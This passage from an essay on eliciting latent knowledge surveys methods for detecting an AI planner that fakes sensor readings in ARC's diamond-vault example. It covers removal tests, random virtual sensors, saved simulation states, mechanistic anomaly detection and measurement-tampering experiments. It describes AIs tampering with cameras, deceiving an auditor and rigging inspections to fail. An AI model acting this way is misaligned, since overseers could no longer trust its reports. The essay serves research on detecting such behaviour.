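However, removing the diamond this early misses some fakes. Suppose thieves film the pedestal at 1 a.m. and start feeding that footage to the camera at 2 a.m. If the diamond was never there, they film an empty pedestal, so the final picture changes and the camera appears to track the diamond. Deleting the diamond at 3 a.m. would expose the trick, because the picture would stay the same. But the owner has no real recording of the vault at 3 a.m. under a plan that nobody has carried out, so they would have to edit the simulated state. Early removal also changes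 what people do. A guard who finds the pedestal empty at midnight will call the police, and the two runs will then differ for many reasons.

A trained component can also make the edit. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal from Abram Demski that uses the reporter, the component that answers questions about the predictor's internal state. A person asks what would follow if the diamond were gone. The procedure makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer to "gone", then recalculates everything that depends on that change. The person then checks whether the reporter's other answers still make sense.

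ARC's counterexample is a reporter that reads one part of the predictor's state as a signal. When that part looks normal, the reporter gives the answers that a person would believe. When something has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of an imaginary situation and answers accordingly. The smallest edit that produces the answer "gone" is to write "the diamond is gone" in code in that part of the state. The reporter's other answers will be consistent with a theft, although the edit hasn't changed the predictor's representation of the diamond. A removal test that relies on a learned editing rule could fail in the same way.

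### Choosing sensors after the plan

The owner can also fix the plan first and only then choose virtual sensors at random. This is a hold-out sensor whose position the planner can't work out, because nobody has decided it yet. If a fake is visible from a fraction *v* of the possible viewpoints, the chance that *n* random cameras all miss it is

(1 − *v*)ⁿ.

If a randomly placed camera has a *v* = 5% chance of revealing the fake, ten cameras miss it 60% of the time and a hundred miss it 0.6% of the time. A screen in front of one lens is visible from almost everywhere else, so a few cameras are enough. A perfect replica has *v* = 0, so the random draw has to include instruments other than cameras.

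Choosing sensors at random hides from the planner which particular sensors the owner will use, but not which types the owner might draw. A search that scores plans by how often they pass random checks will favour the fakes with the smallest *v*.

### Going back to look for the theft

If the simulation saves its past states, the owner can search them for the moment when the diamond left. A twelve-hour night computed in steps of a hundredth of a second produces 4.32 million states. If the diamond never returns once it has gone, the owner can find the moment in 23 checks by checking the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the theft, and so on. This requires a check that works at every stage, but an earlier state may be easier to judge than the final one, because a replica is much easier to recognise while a thief is carrying it in than when it is on the pedestal.

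ARC describes a series of robberies in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. By the tenth attempt, raising the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames, so the video doesn't show the movement. A simulation with time steps of half a thousandth of a second passes through about four states during the movement, and a virtual camera can take a picture of each. A video model that generates only the camera's own frames has no states between those frames to examine.

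Saved states also let the owner follow the diamond forward from the start, when there is no doubt about which object it is. If the simulation gives every atom a permanent number, as some do, the owner can note the numbers of the diamond's atoms at the start and look up where those atoms are at the end. This would expose even a laboratory-grown copy that passes every chemical test. A learned model that stores only what is at each position has no such numbers, so someone would have to write a rule for following the stone from one moment to the next, including while it is in a robber's pack.

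Interrupting a plan halfway is another way to catch tampering before it is complete. ARC gives an extreme counterexample in which an AI first computes a hash, a short code that depends on every detail of its next 50,000 actions. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions don't match the code. If the owner changes action 34,279 to see what would happen, the motors stop and no tampering takes place.

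This device doesn't protect the AI from someone who looks at saved states, because looking doesn't change the AI's actions, but it could defeat a forked inspection that takes control of the building's motors. Inspection is also limited more generally by people's ability to recognise tampering. ARC's contest rules asked entrants to allow for tampering whose early steps don't resemble, in human terms, tampering that people could detect. The owner could then pause at the right moment and see everything, but still not recognise the tampering.

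### Which test exposes which failure

The results in the table come from reasoning through the vault example, assuming an accurate simulation and a plan that was not selected for passing these tests. The removal test here deletes whatever is in the diamond's usual place, just before the camera takes its picture. A deceived viewer is someone who misses evidence of the theft that is visible in the picture.

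| Test | Blind spot | Replica | Altered camera | Altered signal path | Deceived viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual camera | Yes, with a camera and lamp inside the drawer | No, it reflects the same light | Yes, the test doesn't use the device | Yes, the test doesn't use the cable | Sometimes, if another angle is clearer |
| Forked inspection | Yes, by opening the drawer | Yes, if a test can distinguish the materials | Yes, with an untouched instrument | Yes, with a separate recorder | Sometimes, if the result is easier to interpret |
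| Removal test | Yes, the picture stays the same | No, deleting it changes the picture | Yes, the false image remains | Yes, the false recording remains | Sometimes, if the verdict stays the same when the picture changes |
| Random virtual sensors | Probably, if enough of them cover the drawer | Only with a sensor that responds to the material | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Following the diamond from the start | Yes, it leaves the drawer | Yes, the original leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone can follow it without relying on pictures |

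Replacing the stone with a replica is the hardest failure to detect. To detect it, the owner has to measure what the stone is made of or track the original. If the model is unlabelled, either method requires finding much more in it than a camera.

### Plans that prepare for the tests

Deleting a copy also deletes everything that happened in it, so simulated thieves can't learn from an inspection. But information still reaches the search if the owner uses the results to choose a plan. In the earlier example with a million plans, suppose a forked inspection catches 95 of the 100 fakes and rejects no honest plans. An owner who takes any plan with a good picture and a passed inspection then has a safe diamond 99.5% of the time (1,000 out of 1,005), up from 91%. An owner who insists on a perfect picture, which only 10 honest plans produce, has a safe diamond 67% of the time (10 out of 15), up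 from 9%.

This is a large improvement, but it depends on the inspection catching 95% of the fakes. That figure would fall if the search looked specifically for plans that pass the inspection. A plan that prepares a replica to pass burning, cutting and weighing tests is more complicated, and so rarer, than one that covers a lens, but a long enough search may find it.

Thieves in the copied vault might also bribe or deceive a simulated inspector, as the AI planned to deceive the auditor in the earlier story. So the owner is safer measuring the simulated stone than trusting the inspector's word.

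### Reruns that a learned simulator gets wrong

In a hand-written simulation, the programmers' rules determine what follows from an edit. If the simulation uses random numbers, the owner can save and reuse them so that the edit is the only difference between the two runs. Learned simulators are less dependable here. ARC raises a related problem with using simulations to train honest reporters. Progress in machine learning would make learned simulators easier to build, but getting honest answers out of them would then also be hard.

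An edit can create a situation unlike anything in the training data, such as a diamond vanishing from its pedestal in a vault. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) predicts that predictive models that don't represent separate objects will handle changes of action covered in training, but do much worse when someone intervenes on an object in a new way or when the effects are delayed. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls a rerun that is coherent but gets cause and effect wrong a "counterfactual hallucination". For instance, a model might put the diamond back one frame after its deletion because every pedestal in its training data had something on it. The owner would see an unchanged picture and wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the camera.

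Even in familiar situations, training data may not determine what would have happened in a particular run. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this with an example that also applies to the vault. Suppose a learned simulator draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 to set the brightness of a flickering lamp. When the diamond is present, the brightness is *u*. When it is absent, the brightness is *u* in one model and 1 − *u* in another. Both models produce every brightness equally often whether or not the diamond is present, so no recording of real vaults could be evidence for one model over the other.

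Suppose the owner saves the random number 0.9, deletes the diamond and reruns. Only the diamond changes in the first model, but the second also dims the lamp from 0.9 to 0.1, so the owner may attribute the whole difference between the pictures to the diamond. Reusing the random number didn't keep the rest of the world the same, because the second model uses the number differently when the diamond is gone. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes more generally that if background factors change unnoticed, a rerun no longer isolates the effect of the decision under test. *WhatIf* (2026) states the same limit for robots that handle objects. Two models can predict the same results for every action and still differ on an action's effect in an individual case.

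Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, gives an example that shows how large the uncertainty can be. In terms of the vault, suppose the picture is good in 70% of runs with the diamond and in 50% of runs without it. In one run the diamond is there and the picture is good, and the owner wants to know whether the picture would have been bad without the diamond. If *c* is the proportion of runs in which the picture would be good either way, the probability is

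(0.7 − *c*) / 0.7.

The two percentages only limit *c* to between 0.2 and 0.5. If the diamond's presence never makes a picture worse, *c* is 0.5 and the probability is 29%. If the outcomes with and without the diamond are independent, *c* is 0.35 and the probability is 50%. If *c* is 0.2, the probability is 71%. More runs of the same kind would give more precise estimates of the 70% and the 50% but wouldn't narrow this range.

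Asking an AI to supply the missing information doesn't help. Rovai gave a language model the equivalent figures five times, and it returned 40% every time without indicating that the data allow other answers. In a test with 300 randomly generated causal models, its answer was outside the possible range 28% of the time.

The range is much narrower for an accurate camera. If the picture is good in 99% of runs with the diamond and 1% of runs without it, the probability that a good picture depended on the diamond is between 99% and 100%. The owner can estimate both percentages by rerunning the simulation many times, as long as the model handles the deletion correctly. The uncertainty about individual runs therefore matters most for cameras that are often wrong, including those that thieves often fool.

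*Counterfactual World Models* also offers a partial remedy. Its main example is a boat pushed by a hidden current. To estimate where the boat would have gone on another heading, the method takes the place where it actually ended up and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings:

estimate = observed outcome + prediction for the new action − prediction for the old action.

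The observed outcome already includes the effect of the current, so the method doesn't have to work out the current itself. In four simulated environments, this raised the share of variation in the true outcomes that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining.

The method works when the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. It can fail when objects collide, or when the disturbance changes how strongly an action works, as a worn motor does. A vault has many sudden changes of this kind, such as an alarm that sounds when the weight on the pedestal drops, or a guard who decides to call the police. The method also starts from a real outcome, which a plan that nobody has carried out doesn't have.

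Under the paper's assumptions, the error as a share of the disturbance's variance falls with the square of the time step, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. A short rerun also leaves less time for alarms, decisions and new random events. Both are reasons to delete the diamond just before the camera takes its picture, so the owner would have to find it in the simulated state at that moment.

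## Finding out why the reading came out good

An owner can also keep the sensors they have and investigate why the readings agree. If a camera, a scale and a heat probe all indicate that the diamond is safe, something in the simulator's computation made those readings match. On a quiet night the cause is the diamond itself, but after a theft it could be a very good replica or tampering with the recorder. A method that could tell these causes apart would expose the theft without an extra sensor, and without anyone first having to work out which of the simulator's variables represent the diamond.

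### Two sensors and a glider

The Game of Life, the grid of live and dead cells from the QACI example, is a case small enough to work through. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In empty space, it reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

In ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, imaginary scientists who don't know the rules watch the grid through two sensors, A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A at a rate of

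0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this sequence on 0.01% of steps. That is a hundred times as often, so coincidence accounts for only about one occurrence in a hundred. The explanation of the excess is the glider, which takes four steps per cell and so covers the 25 cells in 100 steps.

The scientists train a model to reproduce their recordings. ARC supposes that the trained model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the states of the two sensor cells. Gliders form in this grid, but the model doesn't label them. To find them, the scientists look for an argument, based on the model's calculations, for why B so often fires 100 steps after A.

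The crudest argument treats every cell as independent of its neighbours. It predicts that 4.8% of cells are live after one step and 0.7% after two. Real grids empty more slowly, because neighbouring cells become strongly correlated after the first step and stable clusters survive indefinitely. The argument also implies that A and B are independent, so it can't explain the excess. A better argument includes the chance that the five cells of a glider appear on the right diagonal, nothing blocks the glider, and the rules carry it through A and then B. This raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, which is less than half the true rate but forty times the rate for unrelated sensors.

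The improved argument also works as a glider detector. It refers to two events inside the model, the appearance of a glider and the absence of obstacles, and the scientists can check whether both happened in a new run. If not, the sequence had some other cause. In this small case, the scientists could read the argument and learn what a glider looks like. ARC wants an automatic procedure because people may be unable to follow the equivalent argument for a network with trillions of parameters.

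A more elaborate arrangement of cells could fire both sensors without a glider, to convince the scientists that one had passed. Random grids almost never contain such an arrangement, but a complete explanation of the excess would still include it, and a detector built on that explanation would accept the fake. ARC therefore asks for slightly less than a complete explanation. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the excess, everything else explains 0.01%, and an explanation must account for at least 99.9% to qualify. An explanation that uses only gliders then qualifies, and every qualifying explanation has to include gliders. The scientists accept a new sequence as a glider only if every qualifying explanation covers it, so they reject the fake because the gliders-only explanation doesn't cover it.

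This rule also rejects some real gliders. A glider gun is an arrangement of cells that emits a stream of gliders. If the training data contain no guns, the explanation will include gliders forming at random at the start. Gliders from a gun don't form that way, so the detector would flag them even when they pass both sensors. ARC hopes to solve this by looking for the latest event that led to both firings, which is the glider's passage rather than its origin. The scientists would consider explanations that account for the usual excess, for A firing this time and for B firing this time, and would flag the case if any of these explanations fails to link the two firings. ARC isn't sure that this will work.

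Another difficulty is that checking every qualifying explanation would make every new run look suspicious. Any new run has some feature that was rare in the training data, such as a particular combination of live cells. Someone could restrict the glider explanation to runs without that feature, and the restricted version would still cover nearly all the training data but not the new run. Accepting only the simplest explanation might prevent this, but ARC is instead trying to define explanations in a way that rules out such restrictions.

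### The normal reason for a good picture

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the vault. The owner starts with a trusted set of cases where the diamond appears safe and really is. The predicted readings in these cases follow a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, cameras at different angles show consistent views of it, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. Mechanistic anomaly detection means explaining this pattern from the model's internal calculations, then flagging any new case where that explanation doesn't account for the good reading. ARC calls the explanation from the trusted cases the "normal reason".

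Suppose the cameras normally show a diamond because they record light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that stays in place. If thieves put a screen in front of the lens, the cameras no longer record that light. If they swap the diamond for a replica between two frames, the cameras still record light from the pedestal, but the atoms there didn't stay in place. Even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom, the reason for the reading would not be the normal one. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because their bonds withstand small disturbances, whereas the thieves engineered a huge disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind.

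The replica looked real however many cameras were used, and it also passed the removal test. Mechanistic anomaly detection could in principle expose it with the existing cameras, because it examines how the picture was produced as well as what it shows. This requires the simulator to represent what happened to the stone, which a predictor of camera frames may not do.

An unusual input isn't necessarily an anomaly in this sense. If the owner repaints the vault green, the picture will look unlike any in the trusted set, but it will still show a diamond for the normal reason. ARC puts the distinction in terms of a function *f*(*x*), which could measure how strongly the model predicts a picture of a diamond for input *x*. Let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input *x*\*, the question is how much of the difference

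*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones.

Answering this requires a definition of "explanation", and ARC says it doesn't yet have an adequate one. Its main candidate is the kind of heuristic argument used in the glider example, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Another is causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research method that tests a proposed explanation by replacing the internal activity the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model behaves the same. Even with a good definition, someone would have to find the explanation inside a real model, and ARC thinks there is a good chance that this is impossible.

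### A test that primes and impostors both pass

The causes of a reading might also be impossible to tell apart with a practical amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. For a number *n* and a random smaller number *a*, the test checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. If *n* is prime, it always does. With *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 isn't prime.

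A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and because subtracting one from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, so two different mechanisms produce the same result.

There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a randomly chosen number that passes for every *a* is almost certainly prime. But someone who searches for a passing number that is greater than 17 and divisible by 17 will find only Carmichael numbers, beginning with 561. ARC compares this selection effect to a search for plans with good readings that finds tampering, because tampering meets the search's other requirements more easily.

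Mathematicians can show that 561 isn't prime with a stronger test. If *n* is prime, a number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* must leave a remainder of 1 or *n* − 1. When *n* is 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 but its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67, so 561 can't be prime. ARC points out that there is no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a stronger one, and that people didn't have such tests until the 1970s. Training might similarly produce an excellent predictor of sensor readings without producing any practical way to tell which mechanism produced a good reading.

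ARC has not found a function that has two clearly different mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. It still gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would apply to every possible computation, so a failure to find exceptions is weak evidence for it. If it is false, other approaches besides anomaly detection could fail too. If training couldn't find an efficient way to compute honest answers, rewarding a model for them wouldn't help, and studying the model's internals wouldn't reveal one either.

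This problem is less worrying for a simulation that computes the state of the whole vault from moment to moment. If the simulation numbers its atoms, it takes little computation to look up where the diamond's atoms went and so distinguish the original from a replica, however clever the thieves are. The risk is greater with a learned predictor that has developed its own way of computing the readings.

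### Four datasets with fake positives

Roger and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to exploit this structure. Besides the Python vault and the stories about an AI and an auditor, they built two other datasets in which several measurements can all be good even though the fact they are meant to track is false.

| Dataset | Fact of interest | Measurements | Training cases | Fake positives |
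|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python vault | A diamond object is still in the list | Shine, hardness and printed description | 25,000 | 8% |
| Stories | The AI really met its profit target | Bank website, call to the bank and transaction records | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | A passage meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 2% |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Five to ten test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% |

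The text dataset is the most artificial. Each case has a passage and a list of conditions, each with instructions for rewriting the passage if it meets that condition. If it meets the last one, the rewrite should include expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film, and the measurements check for roughly these features. Other conditions can require similar changes, so all three may appear even if the passage doesn't meet the last condition. The programming dataset is closer to ordinary work. In one example, a function is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first. It passes both tests, which check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

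For the vault, Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones for the actions of the robber and the protector. The easy actions never produce a good measurement when the diamond is gone. These made up the 5,000 trusted cases, half with a diamond and half without. The 20,000 untrusted cases mixed easy and hard actions:

| Untrusted vault cases | Number |
|---|---|
| All measurements good, diamond present | 8,000 |
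| All measurements good, diamond gone (fake positives) | 2,000 |
| All measurements bad | 7,000 |
| Measurements disagree | 3,000 |

A detector's training data include the measurements for every case, but not whether the diamond is present in the untrusted ones. When all three measurements are good in an untrusted case, the diamond is present 80% of the time.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code or text, then compared ways of turning the model into a detector. Several of these use a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal values as input and can be trained without changing the model.

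| Method | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trusted-only training | Trained a model to separate good from bad readings on trusted cases |
| Measurement prediction | Used the predictor's confidence that every measurement would be good |
| Tampering-evidence probe | Trained a probe to separate cases with disagreeing measurements from trusted cases |
| Dirtiness probe | Trained a probe to separate trusted from untrusted cases, using only those with all measurements good |
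| Probing after concept erasure | Removed the internal signal for "all measurements good", then trained a probe on trusted cases |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Trained the model's overall verdict without the untrusted cases that had all measurements good |

The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake positive, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the vault, the tampering-evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four methods, including these three, beat the simple ones. Roger and colleagues describe the gap between these results and those of a probe trained on the true answers as small in one place and large in another.

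The other results were weaker. On the stories, the tampering-evidence probe did best but fell well short of the near-perfect detector trained on the true answers. The dirtiness probe and concept erasure did somewhat worse, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On text properties, the tampering-evidence probe clearly beat the simple methods but did not come close to the detector trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no specialised method beat the simplest ones. The models were also poor at predicting the test results in that dataset, which made every kind of detection harder.

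A detector with a score of 0.93 can still be useful. Roger and colleagues used only the unlabelled scores to try to set a threshold that would let through 5% of the fakes. The tampering-evidence probe let through 3.8%. If it also kept 60% of the real successes, it would pass 4,800 real successes and 76 fakes in the untrusted vault cases. A good reading that passed would be right 98% of the time, compared with 80% without the filter.

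It is less clear what the vault detectors had learned. The researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, and the results hardly changed, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than on its knowledge of Python. The detectors worked about equally well on actions that hadn't appeared in training, so they hadn't just memorised the templates. But the test left out cases in which the diamond was present and some measurement would have come out good even if it were missing. An owner would meet such cases whenever a plan both protected the diamond and interfered with a sensor.

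### Why a botched fake is useful

The tampering-evidence probe relies on tampering attempts that only partly succeed. In the Python vault, a robber might remove the diamond and fake its shine but forget to fake its hardness. The measurements then disagree, which almost never happens without tampering in this dataset, so the owner has an example of tampering without knowing where the diamond is. A probe trained on many such examples may also respond to tampering that faked every measurement, if the model represents partial and complete tampering in a similar way.

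The number of these examples depends on how the tricks work. Suppose thieves use a separate trick on each of three sensors, and each trick works half the time, independently of the others. All three work 12.5% of the time, and only one or two work 75% of the time, so there are six partial failures for every complete fake. If each trick works 95% of the time, there is only about one partial failure for every six complete fakes. If the thieves instead break into a recorder that stores all three readings, there may be no partial failures. A common cause therefore makes extra sensors less useful and also removes the evidence that this method needs.

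Disagreement between measurements is also poor evidence of tampering when it can have other causes. An incorrect program often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, and 45% of the untrusted cases in the programming dataset were like this. In the text dataset, measurements could disagree by chance. Roger and colleagues think these two datasets are less realistic because failed tampering doesn't provide strong evidence in them, but they are unsure whether this explains the poor results. They also expect their methods to fail in some important real cases.

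Training can also remove partial failures. A planner rewarded for good readings learns to avoid plans that leave sensors in disagreement, so it may produce many plans that really work and many that fake every reading, but few that fake only some. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create partial fakes, or training a copy of the planner to tamper in a safe environment. A search over a million simulated plans also produces many rejects, and the simulation's owner can use those whose sensors disagreed as training examples.

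Thieves who act on their own complicate this further. Suppose they try to disable a camera and the building's AI stops them. The diamond is safe, but the model's internal activity may resemble its activity when tampering succeeds, because evidence of tampering could easily have appeared in both cases. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't tell the two cases apart.

The probe can also learn to detect the wrong thing. In a variant of the stories, the researchers added a note stating whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The probe then stopped working, apparently because it had learned to detect whether the auditor would notice something instead of whether tampering had occurred. A fully successful fake leaves nothing for the auditor to notice. Training a whole new model to detect the evidence worked much better than training a probe on the existing predictor,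 scoring 0.9 to 0.95 for some versions.

The data stayed fixed in all these experiments, so nobody was trying to evade the detectors. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post from the same group, argues that detecting tampering is still more likely to work than training a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the general case.

### Detectors that work on one model and fail on another

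Later experiments had less consistent results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions in two ways. The model was to answer as well as it could if the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They then tested whether a detector could identify which method the model was using from its internal activity.

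The trusted examples were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test questions were hard ones with new names of both kinds. Some detectors learned only from the trusted examples, while others could also learn from the test questions, without labels for the kind of name. An earlier version of the task used only two names, so detectors could do well by noticing whether the prompt mentioned Alice. Adding names lowered the scores on many tasks. With any trusted set, a detector can learn to recognise an incidental difference between trusted and untrusted cases instead of a difference in mechanism.

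The table shows average scores across the detectors on four of the ten tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection was generally good for arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. In the population task, the correct answer was accidentally always "true" in the trusted questions and never "true" in the corresponding test questions. This flaw may have made the detectors less accurate on Llama, although they still worked on Mistral. The sentiment task had no such extreme imbalance, and both models had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, but detectors still scored close to chance.

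Trying many detectors didn't help much, because they tended to fail on the same tasks. Two detectors that used the model's internal values in different ways had scores with a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers of the network. Detectors that instead estimated how changes inside the model would affect its answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types didn't help. Another detector, modelled on one that had caught language models with hidden bad behaviour, did much worse here than the original had.

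Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be good enough when little is at stake. They would want to test a detector on something close to its intended task before using it for anything important, because its accuracy could fall to chance on a new task. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

A weak detector hurts the vault's owner by rejecting honest plans. If the detector's scores for honest and fake plans follow two bell curves of equal width, the owner can calculate how many honest plans it accepts when set to catch nearly every fake. The second and third rows use roughly the best average scores that Johnston and colleagues obtained on Mistral and Llama with detectors trained only on trusted data.

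| Detector's score | Honest plans kept when it catches 95% of fakes | Honest plans kept when it catches 99% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 67% | 41% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.76 | 26% | 9% |

In the earlier example, 10 honest plans and 100 fakes produced a perfect picture, so 9% of the perfect pictures were accurate. A detector with a score of 0.93 that caught 95 of the fakes would leave about 7 honest plans and 5 fakes, raising that share to 57%. A detector with a score of 0.76 would raise it to 34%. Both estimates assume the search hasn't adapted to the detector.

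### Where reading a model's internal state stands now

Researchers still can't fully explain how large neural networks work, but they have built tools that describe parts of a model's internal activity in words. Such tools could help someone search an unfamiliar simulator for signs of a theft. But a tool like this is itself a kind of reporter, and it could become a human simulator if its training rewards descriptions that people find convincing. Its users would need to test it on cases where the viewer is wrong and somebody knows the truth. Tools that work on language models also may not work on a simulator whose variables represent light and matter instead of text.

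ARC's method doesn't require people to understand the explanation, so the difficulty of producing readable accounts of whole networks isn't a direct argument against it. It still needs explanations that a computer can find and check, and nobody has produced one for a large model's representation of a vault. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a theoretical researcher who spent a little over a year at ARC, explains why its author became sceptical of the programme. A more recent account by an ARC researcher describes a different emphasis, in which the hope is to detect structure as training adds it to a model, then use that structure to estimate the model's behaviour from its internal workings.

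### Pointing at the diamond without defining it

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to solve ontology identification. It avoids the step that seemed hardest, which was defining a diamond in terms of the model's variables. Instead, the owner uses the sensor readings to specify the diamond indirectly, as whatever normally makes the cameras agree. An automatic search for an explanation then has to locate that thing inside the model, which is still ontology identification.

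The target is only as precise as the trusted cases. If the stone was already a replica when the owner collected the trusted cases, the normal reason for a good picture will be that the replica stays in place, and the detector will never flag it. If every trusted case has the same lamp above the pedestal, a new lamp could trigger an alarm. In a simulation, the owner can easily produce varied trusted cases by starting from a state in which the diamond is known to be real, changing the lighting and camera angles, and running the vault for an hour with nobody in it. However, these cases leave out the guards, moving walls and attempted break-ins that a real protection plan involves.

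The method also doesn't fully answer the owner's question, because it tests only whether the picture is good for the same reason as before, and the diamond can be safe for a new reason. For example, a plan might lower the diamond into an underground chamber and have a second camera film it there. The detector might flag this plan even though the diamond would be safe, as it flagged gliders from a gun. ARC accepts that a detector that rejects everything unusual would be useful but wouldn't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

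These false alarms matter little to an owner with thousands of candidate plans, who can discard every plan the detector flags. They matter much more if only an unusual plan can protect the diamond. The owner would then have to work out whether the picture looks good because the plan improved the vault or because it faked the picture, and the trusted cases contain no example of either.
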